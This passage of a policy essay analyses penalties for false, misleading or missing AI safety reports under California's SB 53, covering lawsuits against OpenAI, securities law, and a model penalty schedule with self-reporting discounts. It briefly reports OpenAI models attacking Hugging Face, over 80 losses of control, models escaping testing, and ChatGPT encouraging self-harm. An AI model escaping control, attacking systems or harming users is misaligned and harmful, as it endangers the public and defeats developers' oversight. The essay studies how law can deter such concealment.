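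OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports that OpenAI has published since the attack, and to its stronger safeguards (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). This is a reasonable answer to the charge that OpenAI is unusually dangerous. It is a weaker answer to the charge that OpenAI described its testing inaccurately, because a company can misdescribe a problem that its competitors share.

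The suit's caption cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Neither the caption nor the complaint's opening paragraphs cite SB 53. The unfair competition law covers unlawful business practices as well as deceptive ones, so California could still try to use a breach of SB 53 as an example of an unlawful practice. But the penalties the state seeks come from the unfair competition law.

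Bonta may have had practical reasons to prefer the older laws. The unfair competition law has no good-faith exception like SB 53's, and public nuisance law covers the dangerous testing as well as OpenAI's statements about it. California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them, while SB 53's penalty clause provides only for penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

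The maximum penalty under the unfair competition law is much smaller, at $2,500 per violation, but a court may find a great many violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The penalties, imposed under this law and a similar one on advertising, were $1,250 for each of more than 240,000 violations. At the full $2,500, 400 violations would match SB 53's cap, and 80,000 would reach the $200 million that would deter the fictional lab. Counts that high are plausible for a claim in consumer advertising, but much less so for a sentence in a technical document that few people read.

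California also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. According to the California Attorney General's Office, the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office. The figure of more than 80 losses of control came from OpenAI's admission to the office, and officials might never have learned it without an investigation.

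### Suits over claims that ChatGPT was safe

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI CEO*, from the Florida Attorney General's Office, accuses them of ignoring repeated warnings and falsely assuring users that ChatGPT was safe when it encouraged self-harm and violence. The state is suing under its deceptive trade practices law and for negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. It wants to hold Altman personally liable and is seeking penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, the latter according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

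More states sued in October. Boone reports that by the time of California's suit, at least eight states had accused OpenAI of harming children and of deceiving adults through a chatbot that gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to hurt themselves or others. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would continue to improve it.

These suits and California's all allege that OpenAI's assurances were misleading, but they rely on different evidence. The states can compare the assurances with conversations that users already have, such as a family's record of what ChatGPT wrote to their child. Almost nobody outside OpenAI saw how it tested its models, so California has to prove its case largely from the company's own records. This makes the dispute over the subpoenas more important.

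The states could not easily have used a law like SB 53 against claims about ChatGPT. A chatbot that harms one person at a time does not create a catastrophic risk as such a law defines it, because the definition requires a single very large incident. General consumer law has no such requirement.

Officials in other states have also objected to what OpenAI said after the Hugging Face attack. In August, the Iowa Attorney General's Office led 15 states in demanding an explanation. Attorney General Brenna Bird accused the company of downplaying the breach and responding vaguely in public. A company can face a second accusation of deception over how it announces an incident. This gives developers another reason to disclose as little as they can, unless the law also requires them to announce the incident and specifies what they must include.

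### Safety statements in offering documents

In October 2026 Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, which brings its statements about safety under securities law. Once its registration statement takes effect, investors can sue under Section 11, which covers omitted facts as well as false statements.

Damages depend on investors' losses, so they can far exceed the penalties in AI safety laws. Suppose the fictional lab sells $2 billion of shares while hiding its biology result, and the shares fall 10% when the result comes out. Investors could claim about $200 million, which is the amount needed to deter the lab if it has a one-in-ten chance of paying. Directors and the banks that sell the shares need to show that they investigated, so they have a reason to ask for the lab's test records before the sale.

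Courts usually dismiss vague claims like "safety is central to our mission" as puffery, meaning boasts that no reasonable investor relies on. A claim that outside experts test every model before release carries more risk because it is specific enough to be false. Forecasts also have less protection than usual when a company first sells shares to the public, because the 1995 safe harbour does not cover that sale.

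Risk warnings can also mislead investors. In 2018 Google discovered a software flaw that had exposed the private data of users of its social network, Google+, and did not disclose it. Its parent company, Alphabet, told investors in its next quarterly reports that its risks had not materially changed. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit allowed investors to sue, because describing a danger as hypothetical can be misleading if it has already happened. Alphabet later settled for $350 million. By the same reasoning, an AI developer that warns investors its models "could" escape from testing takes a legal risk if it knows of serious escapes that it has not disclosed.

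The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has brought several cases over false claims about AI, but most concerned companies that exaggerated what their AI could do. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a total of $400,000 over claims about their use of AI. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation, which sold a system for taking drive-through orders, had misled investors about how much the system relied on human workers, but imposed no civil penalty. In April 2025 the SEC sued the founder of Nate, a shopping app, alleging that he had raised more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed purchases when contract workers were completing them by hand.

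For an AI developer that hides a dangerous capability, Boeing's case is a better precedent than cases about exaggerated capabilities. After a 737 MAX crashed in 2018, Boeing assured the public that the plane was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". According to the SEC, Boeing had already identified a continuing safety problem with the plane's flight-control software. In 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million, and its former chief executive $1 million, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC needed to show only negligence.

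However, securities law protects people who buy shares, and their interests may differ from the public's. A crash is bad for an aircraft manufacturer's share price, but investors might welcome a test showing that a model is extremely good at hacking, since the same skill can make it valuable to customers. If disclosing the result would not have lowered the share price, investors would have little to claim, even if the omission endangered the public.

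### Which failures have led to cases

| Accusation | Kind of failure alleged | How outsiders learned of it | Known official response |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI published no loss-of-control assessments | Missing document (a required part) | The Midas Project compared public documents | No case |
| OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without promised safeguards | Broken framework | The Midas Project compared public documents | No case |
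| OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face | None, since no report was due | The victim noticed | An investigation, then a suit on other grounds |
| OpenAI misdescribed its testing | Misleading statement | The attack, then an investigation | California's suit |
| OpenAI misdescribed ChatGPT's safety | Misleading statement | Harm to users | Suits by Florida and other states |

So far, states have sued over misleading statements and not over missing documents. Every one of these suits followed visible harm, while neither of the Midas Project's complaints identified a victim. It is therefore unclear from these cases whether officials care more about misleading statements or were responding to the harm. SB 53 was also less than a year old when California sued, and investigations take time.

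None of the cases began with a withheld test result. This doesn't show how often developers withhold them, because the public record would look the same whether they had hidden many bad results or none.

The accusations also do not show that OpenAI discloses less than its competitors. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of omitting a loss-of-control assessment because the company's framework named that risk and described three tiers for it. A developer that had promised only "appropriate testing" would have given the Midas Project much less to check.

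## A penalty schedule for safety reports, model cards and evaluation results

Under a $1 million cap, the fictional lab profits whether it lies about its biology result, leaves it out or publishes nothing. The schedule below shows penalties that would make all three unprofitable. It is only an illustration, based on invented figures: hiding the result is worth $20 million to the lab, regulators catch and penalize one lie in ten, and they wrongly penalize one honest report in fifty.

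### Three conditions on two penalties

Let *M* be the penalty for a missing report, which regulators always notice, and *F* the penalty for a false one. Let *G* be the lab's gain from hiding the result, *p* the chance of a penalty for a lie, *h* the chance of a penalty for an honest report, and *C* the other costs of publishing. The earlier calculations give three conditions:

- Saying nothing must not pay, so *M* ≥ *G*.
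- Lying must not pay, so *pF* ≥ *G*.
- An honest report must cost less than silence, so *hF* + *C* < *M*.

The last two conditions put *F* between *G*/*p* and (*M* − *C*)/*h*. If the penalty for a missing report is $20 million and publishing costs nothing, the penalty for a lie must be at least $200 million and less than $1 billion. If publishing costs the lab $5 million, the upper limit falls to $750 million.

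| Chance of a penalty for a lie | Chance of a penalty for an honest report | Lowest penalty that deters lying | Limit above which honest labs stay silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | $40 million | $1 billion |
| 10% | 2% | $200 million | $1 billion |
| 5% | 2% | $400 million | $1 billion |
| 2% | 2% | $1 billion | $1 billion (no range left) |
| 10% | 0.1% | $200 million | $20 billion |
| 10% | 5% | $200 million | $400 million |
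| 10% | 10% | $200 million | $200 million (no range left) |

The range disappears once an honest report is as likely to be penalized as a lie. A legislature could restore it by raising the penalty for a missing report. If honest and false reports each had a 2% chance of being penalized, a $40 million penalty for a missing report would allow a penalty for lying of between $1 billion and $2 billion. Many developers couldn't pay that, so it would be better to catch more lies or to protect more honest mistakes.

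The third condition covers a lab with a good result. A lab with a bad result has less reason to be honest, because a truthful report also brings the delay. If that report carried the same 2% risk of a mistaken penalty, the penalty for a lie would have to rise to $250 million and the penalty for a missing report to $25 million. The law can avoid these increases by never penalizing an honest error that makes a model look more dangerous than it is.

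### The lab's seven choices

The law fines a lab $25 million for each risk in its framework that a report leaves out, and $300 million for hiding a dangerous result behind a report that looks complete. If the framework covers four risks, the fine for a report that omits all of them is $100 million.

| | What the lab does | Can officials see the gap? | Penalty | Average cost to the lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
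| 1 | Reports the result in full | No gap | None | $20 million (the delay) |
| 2 | Denies the result | No | $300 million | $30 million |
| 3 | Reports only the weaker tests | No | $300 million | $30 million |
| 4 | Leaves out the biology section | Yes | $25 million | $25 million |
| 5 | Publishes no report | Yes | $100 million | $100 million |
| 6 | Withholds this one result | No | $300 million | $30 million |
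| 7 | Never runs the test | Yes, if the law names the test | $25 million | $25 million |

Reporting the result is now the cheapest choice. The penalties are also somewhat above the minimum, so that they still help if the lab has more at stake. If the delay would cost $40 million, the lab will break the law, but leaving out the biology section costs it less than lying, and officials can see that a section is missing.

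If the penalty is charged separately for each missing risk section, a lab that leaves one out still has a reason to publish the other three. With a single $25 million penalty for any gap, it could leave out the rest at no extra cost.

The half-truth and the withheld result carry the same penalty as the lie because they are equally hard to detect. The penalty deters withholding only if the law clearly requires the lab to report the result. If a dispute over that duty cut the chance of a penalty to 5%, withholding would cost the lab $15 million on average, less than it would gain.

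The $25 million charge for skipping a named test is enough to deter even a lab that is certain the result would be bad, because testing and reporting would cost that lab $21 million. It also deters a lab that has failed the test from pretending it never ran it.

The law should adjust these amounts for state of mind. A developer that made a reasonable mistake should pay nothing, and a careless one should pay enough to make checking worthwhile. In the earlier example, $1 million of checks cut the chance of a penalty for an error from 2% to 0.5%, so the penalty for a careless error would have to exceed about $67 million. British tax law sets its maximum for carelessness at 30% of the maximum for deliberate and concealed wrongdoing, and the same proportion here would be $90 million.

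A lower penalty for carelessness gives liars an excuse, because a lab caught denying a result can blame an employee who copied the wrong row. To keep the average penalty for a detected lie above $200 million, investigators would have to prove more than carelessness in just over half of the cases. This is easier if the $300 million penalty covers reckless false statements as well as knowing ones. The British tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), consulted on a similar extension of the criminal law in *Introducing a criminal offence for making reckless untrue statements or declarations*.

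The law could also charge a tenth as much for hiding a result that crosses none of the lab's danger thresholds, since the lab usually gains less by hiding it. If a section is missing, nobody outside the lab knows what it would have contained, so officials have to assume the worst and charge the full penalty. They could refund most of it if the lab later publishes the section and shows that its model was below the threshold.

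### Model cards, evaluation results and incident reports

A model card usually gives a verdict on each risk, such as "this model does not materially increase the risk of a biological attack". Honest developers are more likely to get these verdicts wrong than to misreport a score. Jackson and colleagues note that experts haven't agreed on the best available methods for modelling AI risk. If regulators penalize 5% of dishonest verdicts and 5% of honest ones, and the penalty for a missing section is $25 million, the penalty for a false verdict must fall between $400 million and $500 million. No legislature could set a penalty that precisely.

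It would be safer to penalize a verdict only if the developer didn't believe it or left out facts that undermined it, roughly the rule in *Omnicare*. Developers could also date their verdicts and state which model version each one covers. Brundage and colleagues recommend something similar for audits, because an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

False evaluation results can carry much heavier penalties because scores, model versions and numbers of runs are facts that regulators can check against records. If regulators penalize 20% of false scores and 0.1% of honest ones, any penalty from $100 million to $25 billion meets the conditions. The law should therefore require developers to file every run of a named test with the regulator, even if the public card only summarizes them. The lab could then hide its result only by falsifying the list.

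Incident reports need different rules because speed matters more than accuracy in the first notice. Kaplow and Shavell point out that early news of a toxic spill may help limit the damage. Early news that a model has escaped its developer's control may help in the same way. A first notice sent within 24 hours will often contain mistakes, so the law should not penalize honest ones if the developer corrects them as it learns more.

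A missing incident report should carry a larger penalty than a missing model card, because officials may never learn of the incident. Outsiders notice some serious incidents, as Hugging Face did with one. If they notice half, a $40 million penalty would, on average, offset a $20 million gain from not reporting. Outsiders rarely notice incidents inside the developer's own network, so the penalty for not reporting those would have to be closer to the penalty for lying. Singer and colleagues say California still has to secure fuller reporting of serious incidents to the government.

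### Discounts for correcting the record

Suppose the lab has already lied. Under Kaplow and Shavell's rule, the penalty for confessing should be no more than the expected penalty for keeping quiet. Keeping quiet carries a 10% chance of a $300 million penalty, an expected penalty of $30 million, so confessing should reduce the lab's penalty by at least 90%.

The discount may have to be larger still if confessing forces the lab to withdraw its model. If withdrawal costs $20 million, and the lab would otherwise bear that cost only if caught, the payment has to fall to $12 million. The lab still can't profit by planning to lie and then confess, because that would cost $32 million in all, compared with $20 million for reporting honestly at the start.

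Kaplow and Shavell think that real discounts are often too small, even where most offenders escape punishment. Two existing schemes support them.

The EPA's Audit Policy divides a civil penalty into a part for the gravity of the violation and a part that recovers what the company gained. A company that meets nine conditions pays none of the gravity part, although the agency can still recover the gain. The conditions include finding the violation through a systematic audit, reporting it within 21 days and, in most cases, correcting it within 60. A company that meets all of them except the systematic audit gets 75% off the gravity part. The agency also won't recommend criminal prosecution of a company that qualifies.

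If $20 million of the lab's penalty represented its gain and $280 million the gravity of its lie, the lab would pay $20 million with a full discount on the gravity portion. With the 75% discount, it would pay $90 million, three times the expected cost of keeping quiet, so it would not confess.

Two of the EPA's conditions would work badly for AI. The policy excludes violations that may have presented an imminent and substantial danger, as hiding a biological-weapons result might well do. It also excludes violations found through monitoring that the law already requires, so a lab couldn't use it for results from compulsory tests.

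HMRC gives a larger reduction to taxpayers who come forward before they have reason to think that it has found the error or is about to. HMRC's *Penalties for inaccuracies in returns and documents* sets out the ranges, as percentages of the lost tax:

| Kind of error | Lowest penalty if the taxpayer comes forward first | Lowest penalty if the taxpayer waits for HMRC | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
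| Careless | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| Deliberate | 20% | 35% | 70% |
| Deliberate, then hidden | 30% | 50% | 100% |

Within each range, the penalty depends on how fully the taxpayer explains the error, helps to measure it and gives HMRC access to the records. HMRC can also suspend a penalty for a careless error for up to two years, and cancel it if the taxpayer meets conditions meant to prevent another error. A regulator could do the same for a lab that agreed to have a second employee check its scores.

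The reductions for deliberate conduct look too small to produce many confessions. Someone who deliberately hid £100,000 of tax pays at least £120,000 after an unprompted disclosure. If HMRC catches him and he doesn't cooperate, he pays £170,000. Ignoring interest, he can expect to save money by confessing only if he thinks his chance of being caught is above about 71%.

In Kaplow and Shavell's model, every guilty party confesses when the discount works perfectly. If investigators sometimes make mistakes, the only people who pay the full penalty for false reporting are then innocent. Real labs won't all confess, but this is a good reason to let a court review the evidence before a lab has to pay $300 million.

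### Do companies that report themselves improve?

A generous discount is easier to defend if companies that use it become more honest or safer. Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that American companies that reported their own violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators had meanwhile shifted enforcement away from these companies, and the improvement suggests that they deserved the reduced scrutiny.

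The companies chose whether to report, so the study can't easily separate the effect of reporting from the character of the companies that reported. An earlier version from 2008, also by Toffel and Short, found that facilities that committed to self-policing had fewer accidental releases of toxic pollution, but the evidence was strong only for those with good past records. Facilities with worse records showed no such effect. A regulator should therefore be slow to reduce its checks on a lab that confesses after a history of violations. Short said in the Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else* that watching companies does more to make such commitments meaningful than warning them does.

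The violations that companies report themselves also tend to be minor. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, compared about 3,400 violations disclosed under the EPA's policy between 1994 and 1999 with those the agency found through ordinary enforcement. Reporting and record-keeping failures made up 91.5% of the disclosed violations but 17% of those the agency found. One telephone company disclosed 511 violations when it admitted that it hadn't told the authorities about batteries containing sulfuric acid.

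A reporting failure can be serious if it leaves firefighters unaware of a dangerous chemical, so Pfaff and Sanchirico also compared the fines the EPA proposed before any discount. By this measure too, the disclosed violations seemed less serious. A discount might similarly lead AI developers to disclose many late documents but few hidden biology results.

It isn't clear whether stronger enforcement would change this. *Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* compared 551 companies that used the policy with 551 violators that didn't, and found no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased its use. Kaplow and Shavell's model would predict an increase, since a discount is worth nothing to a company that expects not to be caught.

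### Confessing before and after an investigation

A large discount for confessing encourages lying if it stays available too long. If the lab could claim its 90% discount at any time before judgment, it would lie and confess only if it was about to be caught. With a 10% chance of that happening, lying would cost it an average of $3 million.

Kaplow and Shavell's solution is to shrink the discount as the evidence grows. Applied to the lab, their rule gives these payments:

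| When the lab confesses | Chance that it would otherwise be penalized | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone suspects | 10% | $30 million |
| After officials start asking questions | 50% | $150 million |
| After officials find contradictory records | 90% | $270 million |

The lab then gains nothing by waiting. If it has a one-in-five chance of being questioned and confesses only then, its expected penalty is a fifth of $150 million, which is again $30 million.

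Officials can't measure these chances in a real case, so a statute needs simpler cutoff dates. The EPA's policy requires companies to come forward before a regulator would probably have found the violation. HMRC normally limits penalty reductions for taxpayers who take three years or more to disclose an error. HMRC's *Reform of behavioural penalties* (2025) reports that some respondents to a 2024 review thought this limit might discourage people from disclosing old mistakes they discover. A safety law could address this objection by counting from the day the lab discovered the error rather than the day it published the report.

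The law also needs a rule for statements that were honest when the lab made them. Suppose the lab reports a score of 0.62 in good faith, then gets 0.85 a month later with better prompts. Readers still rely on the original report. The lab should have a short period, such as the EPA's 21 days, to correct it without penalty. If it knowingly leaves the old score in place after that, the law should treat the score as a false statement.

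Britain plans a similar rule for tax. Under the draft law explained in HMRC's *Correction of Errors* (2026), anyone who learns of an error in a return and doesn't take reasonable steps to correct it would face the penalties for a deliberate error. The law now treats such an error as careless. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group agrees that a duty to correct fills a gap but has concerns about the measure, which it considers a significant change in how the law judges taxpayers' behaviour. Those concerns are weaker for a frontier developer, which has lawyers and can update a web page quickly.

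A lab might still argue about when it "discovered" the error. The EPA's deadline runs from the time any officer, employee or agent has an objectively reasonable basis for believing that a violation may have occurred. Managers therefore can't delay the deadline by telling the testers not to send them results.

### Rules that support the schedule

*Reasons for gaps.* A duty to explain skipped tests could also cover results that the developer left out. The lab would then have to either admit that its biology result exists, which lets an official ask for it, or invent an excuse, which is a false statement. A specific question, such as whether anyone at the company has seen a score above the threshold, would be harder to answer with stock phrases.

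A named officer should sign a statement that the filing is complete as well as accurate, as taxpayers do. Withholding the biology result would then make the statement false, and the government would not also have to prove that the lab was required to disclose that result. Since 2002, chief executives and finance chiefs of listed American companies have had to certify financial reports, and one who knowingly certifies a report that breaks the rules can face 10 years in prison. HMRC can make a director or manager pay some or all of a company's penalty for a deliberate error if that person gained from the error or the company is about to become insolvent.

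An officer who faces prison may ask for a vaguer report. The law can reduce that risk by specifying what the report must contain and requiring the officer to certify only what a reasonable inquiry would reveal. The duty to inquire also matters because a company could otherwise have an officer who knew nothing certify the report.

Daily charges suit missing documents, since everyone can see when the gap began and ended. If the lab's delay would have lasted 40 days, each day on the market without a biology section is worth $500,000 to it. A charge of $625,000 a day would reach $25 million on the fortieth day, while a lab that was two days late would owe $1.25 million. The total should keep growing after that, unlike the American penalty for filing a tax return late, which stops growing after five months. Daily charges work less well for lies, because an error that nobody noticed for two years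 could lead to a ruinous bill.

*Missing records.* An adverse inference lets a court assume that records a company should have kept would have hurt its case. If the lab could halve its chance of a penalty by deleting test logs, lying would cost it only $15 million on average and would be profitable again. With an adverse inference, deleting the logs doesn't help. American federal courts can draw this inference about lost electronic data only if the company meant to deprive its opponent of the data. A safety law could use a milder presumption that the lab could rebut.

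The British draft law has a presumption of this kind. HMRC could send a taxpayer a notice describing a suspected error. If the taxpayer neither corrected it nor explained why there was no error, the law would presume carelessness unless the taxpayer proved otherwise. The rules were still in draft in November 2026, and HMRC could not send notices before April 2028, according to Financial News' *Draft HMRC rules would treat known tax errors left unfixed as deliberate* (2026). A safety regulator could send the same kind of notice when a report has no biology section. The notice would cost little, and an honest developer could answer it in a day.

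A cap set only as a percentage of revenue, like Europe's for larger companies, can be too low to deter a smaller developer. A better cap would be the larger of a share of revenue and a multiple of the gain (15 times, in the lab's case). Investigators can often estimate the gain from the company's own forecasts of what a delay would cost. A developer with revenue of $500 million might be unable to pay a $300 million fine, so the law would have to rely instead on checks before release and on the officer's signature.

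Rewards for whistleblowers could help expose hidden results, because employees often know about them long before an auditor could find them. The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. At those rates, a tester who reported a lie that led to a $300 million penalty would receive at least $30 million, enough to replace a career's earnings. If penalties were capped at $1 million, the reward would be at most $300,000. If rewards doubled the chance of catching a lie from 10% to 20%, the smallest penalty that deters the lab would fall from $200 million to $100 million.

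SB 53 protects whistleblowers but does not reward them. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group of people who qualify for protection. A tester who helped write a false report may also fear being penalized. Angelucci and Han, who study corporate crime, observe that schemes offering leniency to employees who report are rare. A safety law could offer leniency to the first employee who comes forward, but not to the officer who signed the report.

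### The case for one flat cap

SB 53 sets a single cap and lets a judge weigh severity, which has advantages over this schedule. A judge can consider facts that no legislature foresaw. The schedule also gives lawyers more boundaries to dispute, such as the one between a careless report and a reckless one.

British experience supports this argument. HMRC has 18 penalty ranges for errors involving income, capital gains and inheritance tax, and 24 for people who don't tell it they owe income or capital gains tax. It says judging behaviour can be costly and slow for both sides. Respondents to the 2024 review wanted fewer and simpler penalties, but most still wanted the law to distinguish mistakes from attempts to cheat. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the government now plans to simplify the system, and may remove penalties for people who disclose early and give a warning for a first careless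 error.

Legislatures also have reason to wait. The schedule depends heavily on how often regulators catch false safety reports and how often they penalize honest ones, and nobody has measured either rate. A legislature that wrote $300 million into a statute today would be guessing at the amount. Singer and colleagues warn that acting too early on AI can entrench policies that don't work.

A high enough flat cap could therefore punish violations about as well as the schedule, because the size of the cap matters more than the number of tiers below it. With a cap of $300 million, a judge could impose a fine of $25 million for a missing section and the full amount for a lie. No fine under a $1 million cap would deter either violation.

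Discretion works much less well for discounts. A lab deciding whether to confess needs to know what fine it will face if it does, and it can't work that out from a promise that a judge will consider its cooperation. Pfaff and Sanchirico report that critics made the same complaint about the EPA's policy, which is only guidance and gives companies no enforceable right to a lower fine. Even if a legislature wants to keep the rest of its penalty clause simple, it should write the discount for early confession into the statute.
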